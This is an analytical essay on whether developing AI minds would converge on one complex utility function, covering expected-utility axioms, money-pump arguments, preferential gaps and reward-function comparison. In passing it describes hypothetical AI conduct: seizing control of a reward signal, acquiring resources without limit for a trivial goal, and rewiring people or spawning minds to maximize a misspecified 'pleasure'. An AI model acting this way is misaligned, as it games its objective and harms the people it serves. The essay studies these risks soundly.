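# Would Many Different AI Minds Converge on One Complicated Utility Function?

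## The claim and the terms it uses

Terminal convergence is the claim that minds with different starting points come to have the same final goals, where a final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. In the most ambitious version, any AI that developed enough would act as a consistent maximizer of some measure of value, whatever it started with and whatever its makers wanted from it. Every other well-developed AI would maximize the same measure, which would be closer in complexity to the full range of things people care about than to a goal that fits in a short phrase.

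If AI minds converged on the same goals, even a well-specified system would drift towards them. Careless design would matter less for the risk of catastrophe if those goals were good, but the effects of careful design might not last if they were bad.

David Hume argued that values are independent of intelligence. On a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, being more rational would itself give a being better values. The philosopher David Chalmers took up the question for machines in a survey paper, *The Singularity* (2010), and a summary on the forum LessWrong, *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, started a long argument in the comments. One commenter, Will Newsome, doubted the usual view that there is no universal morality which "even a paperclip maximizer would converge to". (A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with an alien goal, values only the number of paperclips.) Newsome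 gave his own hypothesis a low probability and attached conditions to it. A second commenter, who hedged less, thought that all superintelligences that plan over an infinite future would end up behaving alike, because all long-term value systems "converge on a single universal attractor".

That last remark runs together several things that need separate arguments, and pulling them apart takes some vocabulary.

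### Preferences, utilities and goals

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. A commuter prefers arriving on time to arriving late. A chess program that always picks a winning line over a drawn one prefers the win, in a minimal sense that implies nothing about feelings. Stuart Armstrong uses "goal" in a similarly minimal sense in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), where an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

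A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For the commuter, arriving on time might get 10, arriving slightly late 7, and missing the morning's meeting 0. For the paperclip maximizer, the number is the count of paperclips. The outcomes are states of the world, and Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, distinguish this kind of function from the goal of a program that only maximizes a reward signal. Such a program may seize control of the signal and leave the world as it was.

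An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the train gets the commuter to work on time nine days in ten and on the tenth breaks down, so that she misses the meeting, while the bus is always slightly late. The train's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the bus's is 7, so a maximizer would take the train. If being slightly late had a utility of 9.5 instead of 7, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the maximizer would take the bus. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, so two minds that rank every outcome in the same order can still choose differently.

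*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), uses an example to show that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour in an AI. The AI's final goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it makes them. It cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so a recount might raise the probability of success from, say, 0.999 to 0.9999, and this would raise the expected utility too. Unless some other action offers more expected utility, the maximizer keeps recounting and acquiring resources for further recounts.

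Some preferences can't be represented by a utility function. If someone prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the train, the train would need both a higher number than the bicycle and a lower one. Preferences are coherent when they fit together well enough for one utility function to represent them, and theorems on expected utility state what this requires.

Armstrong points out that we can always describe an agent that makes a finite number of decisions as maximizing some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact history of choices the agent made and 0 to every other history. Even the commuter with circular preferences passes the test this way, but we can't use the function to predict what she will do tomorrow. Saying that a mind acts "as if" it maximized expected utility is therefore informative only if someone could write the function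 down beforehand and use it to forecast new choices.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. A commenter in the LessWrong thread said he valued riding roller-coasters and playing a dancing game for the sake of fun, and valued fun for the sake of happiness, which was his final goal. Similarly, an AI whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has an instrumental reason to acquire computers, even though it doesn't value computers for their own sake.

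It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone's final goals have changed or only their instrumental ones. One participant in the thread described a devout priest who reads a lot on the internet, stops believing in God and ends up with different values. Another replied that the priest's final goals had probably always been happiness, helping people and understanding the universe, and that serving God had been his way of pursuing them. The same ambiguity arises with AIs. Two systems that both stockpile computers may have no final goals in common. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different final goals pursue many of the same means.

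### Three claims in one

With these terms the ambitious version of terminal convergence comes apart into three claims:

1. Form: developing minds come to act as if they maximized expected utility.
2. Sameness: their utility functions become the same.
3. Complexity: the shared function is complicated.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Bostrom imagines one AI that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that only calculates pi. Both could be flawless maximizers, so the claim about form would be true of them, but they would share no final goal. A thousand exact copies of the commuter with circular preferences would agree about everything, but no utility function could represent their preferences. Most humans have complicated values without having the same ones.

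The third claim is the easiest to overlook. In the comments on Armstrong's paper, Wei Dai suggested that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might therefore come to regard every goal as arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. If all minds reasoned their way to this point, and pleasure is one simple quantity, then sameness would be true but complexity would be false. More generally, a process that strips arbitrary detail out of goals makes minds more alike by making their goals simpler. Convergence on the same *intricate* goals requires much more, because some process has to preserve or create a great deal of detail, and it has to be the same detail in every mind.

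A goal is complicated if a full description of it is long, even if its name is short. One participant in the thread specified a paperclip in a few lines: ten centimetres of steel wire, a millimetre thick, with three half-circle bends forming an inward spiral. Another argued that "happiness" covers a vast space of mental states, including the taste of chocolate ice cream, the feel of silk sheets and the satisfaction of winning at chess. If that is right, even Dai's pleasure-seeking philosopher might have a complicated goal.

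### What counts as development

"Development" covers every process that can change what a mind pursues, and the processes differ a good deal.

In training, developers choose examples and rewards, and a learning procedure adjusts the system until its outputs score well. In self-modification, a system rewrites itself or builds its successor. Chalmers describes a process, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965, where each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. A system that edits itself may also edit its goals. Bostrom notes, for example, that an agent has an instrumental reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever affect a decision.

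Reflection is reasoning about what to want. Newsome's example was an AI whose code puts an infinite value on making paperclips. The AI asks what its creator meant by that, concludes that the creator was after profit, asks why the creator wanted profit, and works its way back to human preferences at large. (Critics in the thread answered that knowing where a goal came from gives an agent no reason to drop it. People who understand evolution still use contraception.)

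Goals can also change across a population without any single mind changing its own. When minds are copied with variation, some variants leave more copies than others. Armstrong proposes running societies of fast AIs under different evolutionary and social pressures to get a *wider* range of goals. Rivalry between firms or states also affects which systems their owners build and release. One participant in the Chalmers thread expected that the United States, China or somebody else would eventually judge its superintelligence loyal and release it in a bid for world domination. Dealings with other minds can also give an agent reason to change its own goals. An agent that nobody trusts loses good bargains, so it may have reason to adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let its partners verify the change.

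The claim is about all developing minds, and AI products competing for customers are a small part of that group. A market is one instance of selection, a process in which some variants grow or are copied more than others because of their traits. In a market, the relevant trait is whatever buyers will pay for. There are few sellers, they train their systems on overlapping material, and laws restrict what they can offer. If their products grew alike, the shared material might explain it, and the similarity would tell us little about an AI that had no customers. Discussions of the future of AI commonly include such an AI. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, sorts pictures of the future into "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs coexist and compete.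 Commercial pressure could operate for a long time under polytheism, but it stops mattering fairly early under monotheism, and the claim has to hold in both cases.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust sentences that begin "every AI will". It does not refute convergence, though, because convergence is a claim about where minds end up, and the number of starting points does not settle that. Stones of many different shapes all become rounded pebbles in a river. A defender of convergence has to identify a process that would make different minds alike in a similar way, and show that it operates in all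 six kinds of development, not only one.

### Possible, likely, inevitable

People who argue about convergence often defend claims of different strength. The weakest is that convergence is possible, meaning that some set of different minds could come to have the same goals. Hardly anyone has reason to deny this, since two AIs that agreed to merge their goals would be an example. A stronger claim is that convergence is likely under stated conditions. The strongest is that it is inevitable, whatever the starting point and whatever anyone does to prevent it.

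Armstrong argues against a version of the claim close to the strongest. He defines convergence as the thesis that all superintelligences of human design would have "one of a small set of goals". He separates it from a weaker thesis, incompleteness, which says only that there are some goals no such superintelligence could have. He argues that convergence would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and tried to prevent it, because people or AIs with a goal of their own generally want their successors to keep it and would use every method they knew to stop it from drifting. He concludes that convergence is very unlikely. Dai objected that "very unlikely" was too strong, since nobody yet understands philosophical reasoning well enough to say where enough of it would lead a mind. That objection seems fair, but it only leaves convergence open as a possibility and gives no positive reason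 to expect it.

The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, is likewise about what can exist, and it leaves open what development will usually produce. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel presses this point against Bostrom in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, complaining that Bostrom treats intelligence as though it occurred in a mathematical vacuum. He thinks a superintelligence built with an idiotic goal and connected to the real world would very likely have that goal subverted and end up with "some different, less idiotic goal".

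Even if Goertzel is right about that, AI minds may not converge. If their goals change through contact with the world, those goals could become more different as easily as more alike. Armstrong asks his opponents why, if AIs will not keep the goals their makers aim for, accidents and faulty implementation should leave a narrower range of goals instead of a much wider one.

Most of the argument is about the middle claim, that convergence is likely under stated conditions, because the answer depends on those conditions. Newsome restricted his hypothesis to AIs that are good at philosophical reflection, and in one comment to "well-designed" AIs. If a well-designed AI is one that ends up with good values, then all well-designed AIs end up with good values by definition. A condition makes the claim informative only if we can check it without first looking at the goals the AI ends up with. Such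 conditions include how an AI learned, whether it can rewrite itself, how many rivals it has, and what they can see of its workings.

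## Whether development pushes minds towards expected utility

The claim about form has the most mathematical support of the three. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. Some writers on AI argue that minds that fail these conditions will, in some situations, give up things they value and get nothing in return, and that a capable mind would stop doing this.

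### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The commuter's unreliable train is a lottery. So is the bus, although it has only one outcome. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
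2. Transitivity. If the agent likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other percentage between 0 and 100.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of X were high enough, and it would keep Y if the chance were low enough.

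An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. The agent doesn't have to do any arithmetic or contain anything that looks like a utility function.

We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. The commuter's utilities were 10 for arriving on time, 7 for arriving slightly late and 0 for missing the meeting. The 10 and the 0 only fix a scale, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but the 7 depends on her preferences. Suppose she can choose between being slightly late for certain and a lottery that gets her there on time with probability p and otherwise makes her miss the meeting. At p = 0.9, the train's probability, she takes the lottery. At p = 0.5 she prefers to be slightly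 late. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, and if that happens at p = 0.7, her utility for being slightly late is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A commuter who dreaded missing the meeting might be indifferent at p = 0.95 instead, which would make her utility for being slightly late 9.5.

This exercise needs all four axioms. Without completeness, she might have no answer for some values of p, and without continuity, there might be no value of p at which she switches. Independence lets us reuse the 7 in any other lottery that has slight lateness among its outcomes, and transitivity keeps these comparisons from contradicting one another.

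### From the theorem to a prediction

So far nothing implies that any actual mind will satisfy the axioms. The argument that developing minds will come to satisfy them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, someone can exploit it, by offering it a series of choices that it makes willingly and that leave it worse off for certain by its own standards.
2. Capable agents avoid exploitation.
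3. So capable agents satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximized expected utility.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument about machines that rewrite themselves. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that such machines converge on one architecture, which he took from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that the machines would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

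Omohundro explained why in a 2008 talk, published the next year as *AGI-08 Talk*. The designers of a system may leave its goal implicit in an algorithm. Once the system can foresee the effects of rewriting itself, it will realize that its later versions will rewrite themselves too, and that they can serve its present goal only if that goal is explicit. It also has to settle conflicts between goals. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. The risk of exploitation gives the system a reason to remove its remaining irrationalities. Business rivals and competing species exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that examines its own design can look for every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet. He expected it to remove them all, as long as this did not take too many resources.

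The argument also has some force without an adversary. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. An AI with no rivals or trading partners could waste its resources in the same way.

### Exploiting a circle of preferences

The first premise is strongest for circular preferences. The commuter who prefers train (A) to bus (B), bus to bicycle (C), and bicycle to train starts with a train pass. A dealer offers her a bicycle for the pass and £1, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. For the same kind of reason, she then trades the bicycle and £1 for a bus pass, and the bus pass and another £1 for a train pass. She ends with the pass she started with and £3 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

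The obvious reply is that she could foresee the loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that foresight blocks the simple version. If she knows that the dealer will make these three offers and then stop, she can work backwards from the last. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with the train pass and £3 less. She would rather keep the bicycle, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and goes home with something she likes better than what she brought.

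But Gustafsson has a money pump that works on people with foresight. In a version adapted to the commuter, the dealer first offers to leave her alone with her train pass for £1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for a bus pass for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for a bicycle, also for free. She knows all this and works backwards as before. At the last offer, she would take the bicycle over the train. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between the bus and the bicycle, and would take the bus. That makes her first choice one between the train with £1 less and the bus, and if she prefers the train by more than £1, she pays. She knew everything the dealer knew, but she still paid for a pass she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. In one of Gustafsson's variants, the agent pays more than a million dollars.

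The first premise looks solid for cyclic preferences if we accept the usual description of the agent's options. But the conclusion needs all four axioms. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

A commuter who would not accept any chance of a fatal crash, however small, for a quicker journey violates continuity. She will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, another to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and so on without end. This may be foolish, but each penny buys her something she wants, so she faces no guaranteed loss. The philosopher Adam Bales points out this gap in the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which Riley Harris has summarized. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable and sees no strong reason to think that AIs would avoid being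 quasi-exploitable. When the possible gains or losses are enormous, the behaviour might even be appropriate.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to justify. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the results that writers on AI safety had cited as proof that agents must either maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses, and finds that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, a result about choosing actions based on observations, connects avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

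An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she may well still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same number as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, but the egg plus a dollar must have a higher number than the egg alone.

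Call the egg plus a dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A, and has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose she starts with A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she might accept. Then he offers her A for B, and she might accept again. Now she has the egg without the dollar, although she could have kept both.

Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. Thornley proposes that she never take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she won't accept A, so she keeps the album. She is no worse off by her own standards, since she never preferred the egg to the album. The same rule defeats every other money pump for completeness.

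The rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if she has foresight and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, where she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The rule would forbid Y and push her towards Z, which she likes less. But by transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so with foresight she would have taken X and never faced this choice.

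Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Thornley's post that money-pump theorems do exist, and wrote one down. It concerns an agent that names a price for switching from any possible world to any other. If nobody can profit by taking the agent through a loop of switches, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles, and Shah had already said that it assumes completeness. They eventually agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the absence of avoidable losses alone, but still disagreed about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

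Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* raises a different problem for agents with preferential gaps. It argues that any plausible decision theory for these agents will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Violating transitivity can expose an agent to money pumps. If Doody is right, the transitivity that Thornley's proof assumes is harder to satisfy than it looks.

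Gustafsson's money pumps also assume that what it is reasonable to choose now depends only on what you can still get. Thornley's rule violates this assumption, because an offer refused yesterday can change what the agent does today. Gustafsson thinks that agents who avoid exploitation by sticking to plans run into other problems. He may be right about what rationality requires, but one capable machine that follows the rule would be enough to refute the prediction about machines, and storing a list of refused options takes little memory. The list keeps protecting against exploitation only if the machine's copies and successors inherit it. A successor without the list might swap the album for the egg and lose the dollar.

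Gaps also matter for the claim that different minds would converge on one utility function. Suppose two agents have identical preferences over eggs and albums, and both follow Thornley's rule. The first starts with the egg plus a dollar, swaps it for the album, and from then on refuses the plain egg. The second starts with the album plus a dollar, swaps it for the egg, and from then on refuses the plain album. An observer who saw only their later choices would conclude they wanted different things. Neither has lost anything by its own standards, so neither is under pressure to change.

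### Whether capable agents would bother

Bales also rejects the second premise. Companies operate in a competitive environment, but many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has any. Suppose three directors rank three sites for a factory, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As a group, they are in the same position as the commuter. Bales also cites evidence that many animals choose more consistently than humans do, which counts against the idea that intelligence brings coherence. One possible explanation is that a mind that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

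As Harris explains, Bales thinks being unexploitable has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to. An agent loses nothing to a money pump that nobody operates. To operate one, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can lose money to someone who knows more about the stock market. Full protection is also computationally intractable, because with a detailed enough picture of the world, no machine could perform the calculations.

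Bales adds that an incoherent AI may have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that is identical except that it prefers A to C. The successor is coherent, and would pay to exchange C for A. But the original AI prefers C to A, so by the original's standards the successor would be paying to make things worse.

These objections are not equally strong. The example of the boards is weaker than it looks, because the machines in Omohundro's argument can rewrite themselves, while a board can't rewrite its directors. Omohundro also already accepted that a system would leave a weakness alone if removing it took too many resources. The remaining disagreement is about how many resources that would take, and Bales is probably right that complete coherence requires more than it is worth.

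Bales concludes only that competition and design may push AIs to behave roughly like expected-utility maximizers in situations they often meet, especially where someone is likely to exploit them, which could include most of their dealings with people. To make specific predictions, we would also need to know something about how developers trained the system. He would use expected utility as one of several models, including game theory.

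### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

Shah argued that even if an AI does act as if it maximized expected utility, we can't conclude from this that it is goal-directed. He based this objection to the argument from coherence on Armstrong's observation that some utility function fits any finite run of choices. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

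In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) illustrates the point with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function over whole histories, built like Armstrong's. Grace also imagines someone who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped him, because he wanted to visit Paris and then come back. By the same reasoning, the commuter may just enjoy a morning of trading passes with a dealer.

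Defenders of the argument reply that nobody had such utility functions in mind. If utility depends only on outcomes, such as which pass the commuter ends up with and how much money she has left, then three swaps that return her to the same pass with £3 less are a loss under any utility function that values money. Gustafsson defends his money pumps with a similar restriction. He treats two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other, and argues that it is never rational to care whether you could have kept the train pass for free.

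The restriction does restore content, because there are now things a maximizer will not do. But Shah answers that it isn't part of the theorem, which works just as well when the outcomes are entire histories. Assuming that an AI cares about the state of the world at the end isn't enough either. A full description of the final state would include the dealer's memories and the wear on the commuter's shoes, so a function of final states can reward a morning of pointless trading almost as easily as a function of histories can. To rule that out, we have to assume that the AI cares about fairly coarse outcomes, roughly the ones that people care about. This may well be true of the AIs that people build, but it is an assumption about what AIs will want that doesn't follow from the axioms. Shah himself told Thornley that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, though they aren't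 arguments from coherence.

### How strong the pressure is

Grace thinks Shah's argument is logically valid but misleading about what will happen. An observer can always invent a utility function for the twitching creature, but the creature's real preferences, if it has any, may conflict with one another. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

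In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than he had at $5. The assistant might like this exact sequence of purchases, but if it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep his money, it has a reason to change its behavior. Its developers have the same reason to change it, and might otherwise lose out to a competitor whose assistant is more consistent. Grace concludes that incoherence creates a force towards coherence, and probably towards goal-directedness as well, but leaves open how strong this force is.

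The best argument that the force is considerable comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviours, and the learning procedure strengthens those that earn a high score. Developers now train systems this way on long tasks and score the result, for example by whether a program runs. A system that keeps undoing its own work uses up its steps and scores badly, so training weakens the habit. Training would also weaken a preference for going round in circles for its own sake, because in almost any environment that scores later outcomes, it would earn a lower score than a preference for getting things done. Animals mostly behave as though they had ranked their desires, presumably because natural selection penalized wasted effort in the same way.

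This answers a good part of Shah's objection, since it explains why an AI might care about coarse outcomes. But the argument also depends on what developers choose to reward. They can score how a system works as well as the result, which gives the system reason to care about both. Training also corrects only what lowers the score, so it won't correct a preferential gap, or even a cycle, among things that the system never has to trade off in training.

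Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives further reasons to doubt that the pressure leads all the way to utility maximization. She describes what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards some result without consistently maximizing anything. A thermostat is a very weak one. A stronger one might be a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y" that together reliably tidied a house. Such a machine would be under no pressure to become more coherent unless some reflex happened to lead it to reason about its own design. Its owners might also prefer it that way, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. If maximizers with slightly wrong goals are dangerous, buyers have even more reason to avoid them.

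Grace also doubts that self-correction always helps. In her example, an AI prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences still form a circle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that most corrections would go better than this one, but she doesn't claim to know.

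Humans have had both the time and the motive to become coherent, but people still make incoherent choices. Many prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. This pair of choices, the Allais paradox, violates independence, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options. Grace points out that humans still choose this way after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that machines have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long, so the human case is only limited evidence about AI.

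Long-task training gives a good reason to expect AIs that steer effectively towards outcomes, which they can't do if they waste much in ways that show up in the results. Such systems will therefore probably look roughly like expected-utility maximizers when they do the kind of work that shaped them. It is much less clear that a single utility function would cover everything else they do. A machine that can rewrite itself might make more of what it does coherent, but these arguments don't show that it must, since it would have to find the inconsistencies, care about them, and judge them worth the effort of fixing.

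### The form of a goal and its content

Even if these doubts are unfounded and every developing mind becomes a perfect maximizer, the axioms constrain only how its preferences fit together, not what it prefers. Bostrom's counter of sand grains and his calculator of pi could trade without ever exploiting each other and still keep their different goals.

Becoming coherent can even give identical minds different preferences. The commuter can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for the bicycle over the train, her ranking becomes train, bus, bicycle. If she reverses her preference for the train over the bus, it becomes bus, bicycle, train. If she reverses her preference for the bus over the bicycle, it becomes bicycle, train, bus. All three rankings are coherent, each has a different favourite, and the axioms give her no reason to choose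 one over another. Three copies of her could therefore end up with three different rankings.

Minds that start out different have even less reason to end up alike. Grace expects a mind that makes its preferences more consistent to look much as it did before, only less conflicted. Omohundro told his audience that he didn't care what a system's goal was, because the same pressures would act on it regardless. He also expected a system with a clear utility function to protect it from change, so any differences between systems when their goals became clear would tend to persist.

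## What it means for two minds to share one utility function

The commuter's utilities were 10 for arriving on time, 7 for arriving slightly late and 0 for missing the meeting. Suppose her colleague on the same route has utilities of 25, 19 and 5. The two have the same preferences even though their numbers differ, because doubling her utilities and adding 5 gives his. The train, which is on time nine days in ten, has an expected utility of 9 for her and 23 for him, and the bus has 7 for her and 19 for him. Both take the train, and they would agree however reliable it was.

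Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding the same constant is called a positive affine transformation. It changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way, so the lotteries stay in the same order. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also a positive affine transformation, and it never changes which of two days is warmer.

The reverse also holds, because an agent's points of indifference fix its utilities, as the 0.7 fixed the commuter's 7. If two minds agree on the best and worst outcomes and have the same point of indifference for every outcome in between, their utilities will match once we put them on one scale. So two minds share a utility function if and only if they rank all lotteries the same way. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. In an example from *Utility function*, a reference page on LessWrong, the step from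 vanilla ice cream to chocolate is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla, and no affine transformation changes that percentage.

We also can't tell which mind wants something more by comparing the sizes of their utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, treating Alice's utility of 10 as equivalent to Bob's is like treating an A in differential equations as equivalent to an A in basket weaving.

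### Weaker kinds of sameness

When people say that two minds want the same thing, they often mean something looser, perhaps that the two make the same everyday choices. Suppose another colleague has utilities of 10, 8.5 and 0. She also prefers the train at 90% reliability (9 against 8.5), so she and the commuter could travel together for years. If the train's reliability fell to 80%, its expected utility would be 8 for both of them. The commuter would stay on the train, but her colleague would switch to the bus.

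Two minds can also have the same utility function and choose differently because they have different beliefs. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who also wanted the diamond but knew where it was would ask for box B, and someone who just liked box A would make the same request as Fred.

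Sharing only a description of a goal is an even weaker form of agreement. Two AIs could both be told to "maximize pleasure" but specify pleasure so differently that each would regard the other's project as a waste of material. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* gives two such specifications. If pleasure means a certain kind of activity in human brains, a powerful AI might rewire people to get the most pleasure possible from lying still on the ground. If it means anything that works as a reward signal, the AI might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at maximum.

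AI researchers face the same problem when they compare reward functions, which score each step a system takes. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects the obvious method of measuring the distance between the two sets of numbers. Multiplying a reward function by a million gives a function that is far from the original but ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order. Two functions whose values are all close to zero are near each other, but they can rank all policies in opposite orders.

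Some differences between reward functions are harmless only in a particular environment. A reward of 1 for either side of a coin is equivalent to a reward of 2 for heads and nothing for tails, but only if the coin is fair. Skalse and colleagues put each function into a standard form that removes the harmless differences, then measure the distance between the standard forms. They prove that this distance gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong function. An earlier measure, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), came with an upper limit on the loss from following the other function's best policy. Skalse and colleagues show that it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case loss as they define it.

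### When a small difference matters

Suppose one mind gives three outcomes utilities of 10, 9.9 and 1, and another gives them 9.9, 10 and 1. A common way to compare lists of numbers is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. Here it is

(10 × 9.9 + 9.9 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (10² + 9.9² + 1²) = 199 / 199.01 ≈ 0.99995.

The first mind would still choose the first outcome, and the second mind would still choose the second. They agree almost perfectly about how bad the third outcome is, but neither would choose it.

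Cosine similarity can be high even when two minds have opposite preferences. If one mind gives two outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, the similarity is 0. Adding 100 to all four numbers changes neither mind's preferences, but it raises the similarity to 0.99995. Correlation ignores added constants, so it correctly gives −1 for this pair. But it is still about 0.9998 for the pair with three outcomes, even though those two minds choose differently.

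If the second mind gets its way in that disagreement, the first loses only 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. More generally, suppose that two utility functions on one scale never differ by more than some small amount e. If the second mind's favourite option is chosen, the first mind loses at most 2e, because the second mind values its own favourite at least as much as the first mind's favourite, and the two minds' values for each of these options differ by at most e. A large loss requires an option that the two minds value very differently and a chooser who finds it.

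A chooser who searches through many options is more likely to find one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a version of this problem known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper models a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. We can apply the model to two minds by treating one mind's utility as the goal and the other's as the measure.

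The result depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the errors both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the chooser can be as selective as about one option in fifty billion before the two minds' rankings of the top options stop agreeing. If huge errors are much more common, choosing more selectively than the top 14% can backfire at the same correlation. In that case, the chooser would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that, in general, optimization stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, and can become harmful when extreme errors are more common.

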